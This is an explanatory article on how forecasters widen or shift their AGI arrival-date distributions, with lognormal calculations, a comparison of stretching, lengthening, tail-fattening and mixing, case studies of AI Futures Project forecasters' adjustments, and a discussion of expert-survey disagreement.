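# How forecasters widen their AGI timelines in response to markets and other outside signals

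## What does it mean to widen a forecast of when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so serious forecasters tend to give a probability for each future year, and these probabilities form an arrival-date distribution. Some forecasters get theirs from an explicit model, such as one that extends the trend in how long a task AI systems can complete. They may then decide that the result is too confident, because the model may be wrong, informed people may disagree with it, or financial markets may not behave as though AGI were close. A common remedy is to widen the distribution, which means spreading the probability over a larger range of dates.

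Widening an AGI forecast can mean at least four different operations. A forecaster who chooses among them carelessly can end up with a much higher chance of AGI next year than any argument supports.

### Why a year is not enough

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report did not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

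Even when AGI is clearly defined, a single year doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord objects to summarizing this as "4 years" because almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5". The same forecast gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later, so a government that planned only for the most likely term would have roughly a one in three chance of planning for the right one.

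The definition can matter more than the evidence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These two milestones sound almost the same, and the answers are 69 years apart. (The survey also found large differences depending on whether it asked for the probability by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.)

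AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Two of them are the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

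The date also depends on whether AGI is defined by what AI can do or by how widely it is used. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only a 50% chance that such AI would be doing even half of those jobs within ten years after that. Someone who defined AGI by its use in the economy would name a date perhaps a decade later, even if they agreed about the technology.

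Vague definitions also widen forecasts. Ord's threshold is AI that changes civilisation, and he offers three examples: AI able to take over from humanity, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* replied that these could happen years apart and need three separate, though related, distributions. A single distribution for all three is broad partly because the forecaster hasn't decided which event to forecast, and better evidence about AI would not remove that part of the breadth.

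### Reading an arrival-date distribution

A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years, a 50% chance of arriving within 6, and a 10% chance of taking more than 18. The median of this forecast is 6 years, and its 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, is 2 to 18 years.

The cumulative probability is the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date. Here it is 10% at year 2, 50% at year 6 and 90% at year 18. The density shows how concentrated the probability is around each date. It peaks at the mode, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that AGI arrives between them.

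A convenient curve through these three points is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. If $T$ is the waiting time in years and $\Phi$ the standard normal cumulative distribution, then

$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln 6}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 3}{1.28} \approx 0.86.$$

The number $\sigma$ measures the spread of log-time. It follows from 18 being three times the median and 2 being a third of it.

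The yearly hazard is the chance that AGI arrives during a particular year, given that it has not arrived before that year begins:

$$h_n = \frac{P(T \le n) - P(T \le n-1)}{1 - P(T \le n-1)}.$$

In this example, the hazard is about 2% in the first year and 8% in the second. It stays near 14% from the fourth year to the eighth, then declines to about 10% by the twentieth. The forecaster believes that AGI is unlikely right away, that the hazard will peak in a few years, and that if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that peak, something has probably gone slower than expected.

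This makes "my timeline is *x* years" ambiguous. The mode of the example is 2.9 years, the median 6 and the mean 8.7, so people could accurately describe the same forecast as a three-, six- or nine-year timeline. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* says most people probably mean the median, though one reader replied that he usually thinks in terms of the mode. The difference has caused trouble in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out, and the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode.

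The mean has a worse problem, because it is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never comes. The median changes much less. If a forecaster put a 10% chance on "never" and applied the example to the remaining 90%, the median would move only from 6 years to 6.8. Forecasting tools also have to allow for "never". The instructions in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, where participants spread their probability over bins of dates, group it with every date after January 1, 2100.

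### Why the late tail is long

The example leaves 4 years between the 10th percentile and the median, and 12 between the median and the 90th. The later gap is wider because the time to AGI is the amount of progress still needed divided by the pace of progress. Suppose the expected pace would deliver AGI in 6 years. If progress turns out three times as fast, AGI comes in year 2, which is 4 years early. If it turns out a third as fast, AGI comes in year 18, which is 12 years late. The usual argument for a lognormal is that when several uncertain factors multiply together (spending, chips, the efficiency of algorithms), their logarithms add, and a sum of many roughly independent terms tends towards a normal distribution. The argument is only rough here, since the factors are few and plainly affect each other.

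Real forecasts are skewed even further to the right than a lognormal, in which the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. In Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's waiting times at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were about 1, 4 and at least 25 years, so the ratios were about 4 and over 6. Ord's own forecast in the Forethought essay has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, which gives ratios of about 4 and 8.

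An answer in *AI Timelines*, a question thread on the Alignment Forum, calls the lognormal a good first guess but says its tails are too small at both ends. One alternative it suggests is the log-logistic, which becomes $P(T \le t) = t^2/(t^2+36)$ when fitted to the same three percentiles. It gives a 2.7% chance of AGI within a year, against 1.8% for the lognormal, and a 1.2% chance of a wait beyond 54 years, against 0.5%. The two curves differ mainly in the tails, which is also where widening a forecast changes the probabilities most.

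### What a model leaves out

A model forecast is the distribution that an explicit model produces before anyone adjusts it by judgement. AI Futures Project produces one by simulation. Its program repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain parameter and computes the resulting date, and the distribution of these dates is the forecast. It reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not the chance that the equations miss something important. The group acknowledges that the model does not take everything into account, and that some parameter values are based on data while the rest are intuitive guesses.

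The group therefore publishes a second distribution for each forecaster, called the all-things-considered forecast, which shows what the person believes after allowing for whatever the model omits. In December 2025, lead forecaster Kokotajlo widened his distribution in both directions but kept the same median, while Eli Lifland, the other lead forecaster, moved his median later.

Some of the adjustment comes from the outside view, meaning evidence from base rates, track records and other people's judgements rather than reasoning about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains an extreme version, in which Tom Davidson forecast AGI using little more than the fact that researchers have tried and not yet succeeded. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and his report on Open Philanthropy's site gives a range of 1% to 18% under other assumptions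 he found plausible.

Recent track records do not support equating the outside view with later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The November 2026 revision by Lifland and colleagues followed a similar surprise. They inferred a speed-up of AI research from an outside evaluator's report. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large.

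### Four ways to change the curve

Each row below starts from the same forecast, with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 18.

| Operation | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 to 18 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Stretching: double the spread of log-time | 6 | 0.7 to 54 | 15% | 26% | 26% |
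| Lengthening: multiply every waiting time by 1.5 | 9 | 3 to 27 | 0.5% | 4% | 21% |
| Fattening the late tail: double the spread after the median only | 6 | 2 to 54 | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| Mixing: 20% weight on a lognormal with median 30 and 80% interval 10 to 90 | 7.6 | 2.2 to 35 | 1.5% | 8% | 22% |

Stretching looks the most innocent, because it leaves the median alone and treats both sides equally. Doubling $\sigma$ replaces each waiting time $t$ with $6(t/6)^2$. The 90th percentile moves from 18 years to 54, which is probably what the forecaster had in mind. But the 10th percentile moves from 2 years to 8 months. The chance of arrival within 2 years becomes

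$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - \ln 6}{2 \times 0.857}\right) = \Phi(-0.64) \approx 26\%,$$

up from 10%, and the same sum for 1 year gives about 15%, up from about 2%.

The shape of the forecast also changes. The mode moves from nearly three years away to about four months away. The hazard is now 15% in the first year and 7% in the seventh, so a forecaster who used to think AGI unlikely at first and likelier in a few years now gives the coming year the highest hazard. This is a strange result if the reason for widening was that bond investors seem unworried. Nobody argued for a 15% chance of AGI within twelve months, and the figure comes only from the decision to stretch log-time evenly.

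Widening a forecast is different from being sceptical about early AGI, and widening it symmetrically conflicts with that scepticism because it gives more probability to early dates. Near-term probability can still be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks the model could be underestimating a speed-up in AI research has a good reason to move the 10th percentile earlier, and should state the possible speed-up as the reason.

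Lengthening a forecast, unlike widening it, expresses scepticism about early dates. It moves the median later, and in the example it cuts the two-year chance from 10% to 4%. It also widens the forecast if width is measured in years, since the interval grows from 16 years to 24, but not if width is measured as a ratio, since the ends are still a factor of nine apart. Adding a flat 3 years to every date would instead keep the interval at 16 years, from 5 to 21, and would rule out arrival in the next 3 years, which few people would defend. The median and the width can also change for separate reasons. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before, and somewhat more confidence in them because its modelling and evidence had improved.

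Fattening the late tail leaves every probability up to the median unchanged and spreads the rest over a longer period. In its crudest form, this halves the density abruptly at the median, so a careful forecaster would smooth the curve there. The method suits forecasters who mainly doubt that AGI will arrive as soon as they predict. Astral Codex Ten keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case its author is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and to leave room for the outside view. But the method implicitly assumes that unknown errors could only make AGI arrive later than forecast, never sooner. After the surprises of 2025 and 2026, I want forecasters to defend that assumption each time they use it, because without it they have no reason to leave the early half unchanged.

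Mixing starts from a different thought: the model is probably right, but there is some chance that it is broken and that a quite different distribution applies. With weight $w$ on the alternative, the new cumulative probability is

$$P_{\text{mix}}(T \le t) = (1-w)\,P_{\text{model}}(T \le t) + w\,P_{\text{alt}}(T \le t).$$

The alternative might be another forecaster's distribution or a base-rate prior like Davidson's. Because the result is a weighted average, the chance of arrival by any date lies between the chances the two distributions give. Mixing therefore cannot create near-term probability that neither distribution had, so it avoids the flaw in stretching. It usually moves the median, though. In this example the median rises from 6 years to 7.6, so the forecast becomes longer as well as wider.

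Whether widening a forecast adds more probability to early or late dates depends on the forecasts mixed in. The alternative used in the table is slow, so the early probabilities fall a little. Mixing in forecasts from people who expect AGI sooner would raise them. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* reported that deferring to others made his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also increased his probability on very short timelines. This is what one would expect if some of the people he deferred to had earlier forecasts than his and others had later ones.

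If a forecaster gives only a median and a long late tail, readers can't tell which of these operations produced them. In the table, stretching and late-tail fattening give the same median, the same 90th percentile and the same 26% chance that AGI takes more than 18 years. But stretching gives a 15% chance of AGI within the next year, while late-tail fattening gives 2%, so readers need an early percentile to tell the two apart.

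## Which rules of thumb have forecasters used, and how far did they move their numbers?

Most published adjustments to AGI forecasts are guesses. Forecasters give their reasons and often exact numbers, but they rarely show how the reasons led to the numbers. AI Futures Project gives the most detailed examples, because its members publish both what their model predicts and what they personally believe.

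### Allowing for unknown errors

In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, so the milestone should come before AGI. Lifland's main reason was that the forecasting model probably had limitations and mistakes nobody had found yet. He also thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress. The model does not simulate data separately and assumes that data quality improves in step with algorithms.

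He had followed the same instinct in April 2025, when his previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, and he chose 2030. He didn't calculate the size of either correction. He was glad he had made the April one, though that doesn't show it made his forecast more accurate. In December he wanted a smaller correction because he considered the new model much better tested, but both corrections added about a year and a half. The December one was smaller only in proportion to the median waiting time, which it multiplied by about 1.3, compared with 1.4 in April.

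Lifland lengthened the forecast and also made its late tail fatter. The model's 90th percentile was about 36 years away, and multiplying that by 1.3 would have put it near 2073, but he chose 2085. His 10th percentile was still mid-2027, a year and a half away.

For AGI, the correction went in the opposite direction. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland put his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half *earlier* than the model's. He thought the model was too slow after the Automated Coder because it left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. He still expected unknown errors to make this later stage slower on balance, but he found the reasons for speed stronger. His medians for the two milestones were 2.5 years apart, compared with about 5.5 years in the model.

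The model already included some of this allowance. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the December post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), pointed out that long tasks are hard to build, which could slow both measurement and training. Lifland replied that he had allowed for this partly by setting a later Automated Coder date and partly by choosing a less favourable parameter in the model. Doing both is reasonable if each allowance is small, but the gap between a model forecast and an all-things-considered forecast can then understate how much judgement went into the result.

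Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, made a similar correction in AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He said this "feels too confident" and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He listed factors the model left out. Some pointed to earlier dates, such as AI companies spending more than the model assumed. Others pointed to later dates, such as the chance that AI systems' poor reliability would limit how much coding they could take over. He thought unknown factors should move the median later.

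Halstead didn't derive these numbers from a formula, but they are close to what mixing would produce. Suppose he gave a weight $w$ to the possibility that the model is badly wrong and no Automated Coder arrives before 2035. The model's probabilities for both dates would then shrink by the factor $1-w$. With $w = 1/8$,

$$0.70 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 61\%, \qquad 0.90 \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 79\%.$$

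So someone who sees about a one in eight chance that the model is broken in this way should make roughly Halstead's correction, and someone who puts the chance at one in three should cut the figures to about 47% and 60%. Stating $w$ gives critics something more definite to dispute than saying that a forecast "feels too confident".

Halstead was more explicit about the time from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In each simulation, he randomly capped this transition at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, to represent the automation of chip research and production. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because real AI research has more steps and possible delays than the model does. Before a final reweighting to match his Automated Coder dates, these limits halve the chance of a transition longer than five years and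 cut the chance of one shorter than six months by a quarter.

The four maximum lengths are still guesses, but anyone can repeat the calculation with different ones. The procedure also cuts both extremes of the distribution, so in this case allowing for what the model leaves out narrows the forecast instead of widening it.

### Adding probability at both ends

When Daniel Kokotajlo widened his forecast in December 2025, he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. These are his adjusted figures, and he did not state how many percentage points he had added to the model's probabilities.

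He had reasons to move his forecast both earlier and later. He felt strongly that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and he had private information that suggested earlier dates. But he was nervous about relying on the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Nobody knew whether an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person a month or a hundred years, and replacing the model's accelerating trend with a plain exponential one delayed his date by five years, to 2034. He also thought that caution, in his case, meant leaning towards later dates. Reasons like these can cancel out in the median while still adding uncertainty, so they justify widening both ends of a forecast much better than a general feeling that forecasts should be humble.

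The two percentages fit together surprisingly well. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was December 2030, five years away, and the end of 2050 was 25 years away, or five times as long. A lognormal with a median of 5 years and a 6% chance of more than 25 has

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 5}{1.555} \approx 1.03.$$

Because a lognormal is symmetrical in log-time, it also gives a 6% chance of arrival within one year. Kokotajlo's 9% is higher, but it was for "things going crazy", which isn't a defined milestone. If he meant the Automated Coder, for which his median was about four years away, a lognormal with the same $\sigma$ gives $\Phi(-\ln 4/1.03) \approx 9\%$. His adjusted forecast therefore looks roughly symmetrical in log-time, although he gave no formula for it.

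Accounts differ on what he did to the median. According to the group's blog, he kept the model's median. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he first pushed every date back by one year, which moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2030, and then widened the result. The group's next update gave his earlier median as late 2029, which fits the blog version. The model could not predict arrival before the end of 2025, because that date had practically passed, so a one-year shift would leave no chance of arrival before the end of 2026, and the whole 9% would have to come from the widening.

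Kokotajlo also wrote that he expected to shorten his timeline somewhat within a few months, once he had more information. A forecaster who expects this has a reason to shorten it immediately. If the probabilities of AGI by a given date that he might hold in March average higher than the one he holds in December, his December probability is too low. By postponing the change, he published a forecast that was less informative than his actual beliefs.

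### Trusting a trend for as long as it has lasted

The research organisation METR estimates how long the coding tasks that AI systems can complete would take a human, and the AI Futures model extends the trend in those estimates. In a footnote, AI Futures Project offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The group says Lindy's Law, the idea that the longer something has survived, the longer it is likely to survive, inspired this rule. The group would not confidently extend the METR trend for thirty years.

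The rule has a simple derivation. Suppose that the present is a random moment in the life of a trend, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is $a$ years old, then

$$P(\text{it lasts at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+x}.$$

The rule of thumb gives a trend that has lasted $a$ years a 50% chance of lasting another $a$ years. METR's series starts with models from 2019, so the trend was about seven years old at the end of 2025. Under the rule, it then had a 58% chance of lasting five more years, to around the model's median in Lifland's forecast, but only a 16% chance of lasting the 36 years to the model's 90th percentile. The simulated dates far in the future are therefore much less reliable than the near ones.

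This answer depends heavily on when the trend began. METR's measurements have risen faster since 2024. If that faster pace counts as a new trend, the trend is only two years old, and its chance of lasting another five years falls from 58% to 29%. Kokotajlo thought the faster pace probably came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a training method in which AI systems learn by trial and error, and that they could not keep expanding it at that speed. On this view, forecasters should extend the older, slower trend.

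Even with an agreed starting date, the rule gives the chance that a trend will break but not what happens afterwards. AI Futures Project lists reasons for a break in either direction. Limits on chips, investment and energy could slow progress, and AI that automates AI research could speed it up. The rule therefore supports widening forecasts more at longer horizons, but on its own it gives no reason to move the median later.

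The group published no adjustment based on the rule. It ran its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, though it acknowledged that reality was increasingly likely to diverge from them. A commenter on LessWrong used the Lindy effect for the opposite purpose, to explain why it is hard not to extend straight lines on a chart for many years.

### "Nothing Ever Happens" and the outside view

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In a footnote, he assumes no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, so the 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 does not include delays from those causes.

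Astral Codex Ten gives separate reasons for moderately late dates, such as a shortage of computing power or a hard limit on current methods. For dates after 2045, Alexander cites the chance that he is fundamentally wrong, what he calls a "naive overapplication" of the Nothing Ever Happens heuristic, and the outside view. He does not say how much of the 25% comes from each.

As a rough calculation, suppose that without these reasons all his probability would fall before 2045, in the same proportions as now. His chance of AGI would then be $0.25/0.75 \approx 33\%$ by 2027 and 67% by 2034. If the probability grows evenly between those dates, his median would be around 2030 or 2031, close to the 2031 he names as his most likely scenario. The allowance for being wrong would then have delayed his median by three or four years, more than twice as much as Lifland's correction for the Automated Coder.

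"Nothing Ever Happens" is a half-joking internet saying that the upheavals people predict usually fail to occur. It is often right about the next week or month, but it is less reliable over long periods. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of going 20 years without it would be only 36%. The saying also doesn't come with a probability. To use it as evidence, a forecaster would have to list comparable predictions and count how many came true within the stated period, which would produce an ordinary base rate. Alexander calls his own use of the saying naive, so he seems to know that he is giving it more weight than it deserves.

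He uses "outside view" to mean giving weight to other people's opinions, not counting how often predictions fail. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow change, other smart people expect it too, and he wants to leave room for the possibility that they are right. He also prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

Kokotajlo objected to this loose usage in his essay *Taboo "Outside View"*. He argued that the label covers different kinds of evidence, which people then treat as equally respectable, and he proposed dropping it and naming each kind separately. In the December post he still avoided this vocabulary, calling his model "gearsy" and saying he disliked the term "inside-viewy".

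Lifland's own history supports the objection. In 2021 his median for transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world) was about 2060, which included a discount because he thought people interested in AI and AI safety were biased, or selected, towards early dates. By mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, and AI Futures Project records that he shortened his timeline that year at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Discounting other people's opinions and being influenced by them both count as taking an outside view, but the first made his forecast later and the second made it earlier.

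Separate names also make double counting easier to notice. If a critic expects AGI late because most technological predictions fail, a forecaster who defers to that critic and then applies the same base rate has used one piece of evidence twice. If Alexander specified how much of his 25% comes from critics, how much from base rates and how much from possible mistakes in his own reasoning, he could revise one part without reconsidering the rest.

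### How the adjustments changed during 2026

In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). (The update's starting date for Lifland is slightly earlier than the mid-2032 he gave in December.) Both had decided that the METR trend was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks.

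Three months of evidence had cancelled out roughly all of Lifland's allowance for unknown errors. This suggests that a correction of a year and a half was small compared with how much his median could change in a short time. It doesn't show that the allowance was wrong, because an unknown error in the model could still delay the Automated Coder.

In the April update, the group also treated the opinions of some AI company researchers as evidence for earlier dates. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in favour. The group gave these opinions little weight because many other researchers expect later dates.

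By August 2026 the forecasters were treating the model differently. Lifland repeated his two reasons from December almost word for word. Kokotajlo no longer widened his forecast. AI Futures Project reports that he accepted the model's forecast for the Automated Coder, except that he made it slightly more confident and moved the date one month earlier. He moved the date because he judged that events were unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

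Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods of estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be gave similar dates. One extrapolated the METR trend, another extrapolated how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the third used the leading AI company's revenue. He called the methods independent because he had chosen the parameters before seeing the results.

The three methods were less independent than they might seem, because they all fed into the same simulation. An error in its treatment of computing power or research would affect every answer. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast the engineering speed-up was growing also relied partly on the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen parameters that supported their existing views. The agreement is still useful evidence about how capable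 an Automated Coder must be, which had been one of the weakest parts of the model. But it provides little evidence about errors elsewhere in the model, which were a large part of the reason for widening the timelines.

### Which rules widen a forecast?

Each row of the table gives one reason for changing a forecast and the change that followed. Only Kokotajlo's first adjustment widened both sides.

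| Reason | Forecaster and date | Published change | Effect on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown errors and data shortages | Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder: median late 2030 to mid-2032, 90th percentile 2062 to 2085 | Lengthens it and fattens the late tail |
| Model seems too confident | Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder: 70% to 60% by January 2030, nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035 | Lengthens it and fattens the late tail |
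| Possible fundamental error, "Nothing Ever Happens", outside view | Alexander, 2026 | 25% chance of AGI after 2045 | Lengthens it and fattens the late tail |
| Conflicting evidence | Kokotajlo, December 2025 (blog version) | 9% by the end of 2026, 6% for no AGI even in 2050, median unchanged | Widens both sides |
| Caution | Kokotajlo, December 2025 (first step of the LessWrong version) | Every date one year later | Only lengthens it |
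| Bias towards early dates among AI enthusiasts | Lifland, 2021 | Median about 2060, with no separate figure for the discount | Lengthens it, with no stated effect on width |
| Trends last about as long again | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | None | Would widen it more at distant dates |
| Omitted automation of chips and the economy | Lifland, January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: median about 1.5 years earlier | Shortens it |
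| Omitted automation and research delays | Halstead, August 2026 | Random limits on the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Narrows the distribution of that time |
| Agreement among three methods | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | "Slightly more confident" about the Automated Coder | Narrows it |

None of the published adjustments in the table was sized by calculating how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Toby Ord's argument for broad timelines starts instead from disagreement among experts, which can at least be measured.

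### Do forecasters cite markets?

In these posts, none of the four forecasters mentions share prices or interest rates as a reason for adjusting a forecast, so there is no example here of widening a distribution because bond investors seem unworried. Three of the four are colleagues, so their posts are little evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere.

Forecasters have used AI companies' revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive, and in December 2025 this method gave fairly early dates. AI Futures Project estimated that the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this method some weight, though less than he gave the model.

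He also committed in advance to treating at least fourfold growth in AI revenue in 2026 as evidence for earlier AGI, and a doubling or less as evidence for later AGI. He did not say how far either result would move his median, or whether it would widen his distribution.

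## How much should disagreement among experts widen the distribution?

In March 2026, Toby Ord argued in an essay for Forethought that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over AGI dates, but he gave no formula for its width. The width depends on how a forecaster combines the experts' forecasts. Given the same two forecasts, one standard method can produce an 80% interval that ends after 15 years, while another can produce one that ends after 24.

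### Ord's argument

Ord starts from the fact that informed people disagree. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster Ege Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

Ord argues that nobody can reliably tell which of these experts has the best judgment about timelines. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be right, but when two people are equally good at forecasting, the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

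The argument depends most on this second premise, which is disputable. Track records are some evidence of who forecasts better, and people who expected fast progress have recently done better than those who didn't. But these records cover short periods, and every group has its own weaknesses. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that forecasters on the platform Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI. It also cites 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions. In 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to expect AGI sooner, their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

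Ord observes that many experts already hold broad distributions, even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. He repeated the median and interval in July 2026, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

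Ord's forecast is not much broader than Kokotajlo's when measured as a ratio. The upper end of Ord's interval is 33 times the lower end, and the upper end of Kokotajlo's was at least 25 times the lower end. Their median waits differ more, at 12 years for Ord and 4 for Kokotajlo.

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their distributions had the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped considerably. Ord thinks "you could do a lot worse" than mixing the three. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier, so a mixture of their current views would probably be narrower.

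### How far apart the experts are

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of its latest round, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round, the date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task.

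Giving a single year as the forecast hides most of the disagreement among experts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the individual survey answers from 2023. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, their median answer was 20 years, but the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

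The wording of the question changed the answers about as much as the choice of expert did. Half the respondents named a date for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given date. The table shows their median answers.

| Milestone | Respondents who named a date | Respondents who gave a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 50% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
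| Machines can do every occupation | 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 | 10% chance within 50 years |

For the first milestone, asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the median predicted wait. The published summary, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, averages the answers to both versions of the question. It gives a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, but the chance of them doing every occupation doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

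Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. AI Impacts suspects that its sample includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the journals and conferences from which it draws respondents. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. A survey that misses company researchers therefore probably leaves out some of the earliest dates.

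The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 339 experts for ranges as well as best guesses (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Across all the questions that allowed a range, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AGI itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes it as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming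 they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

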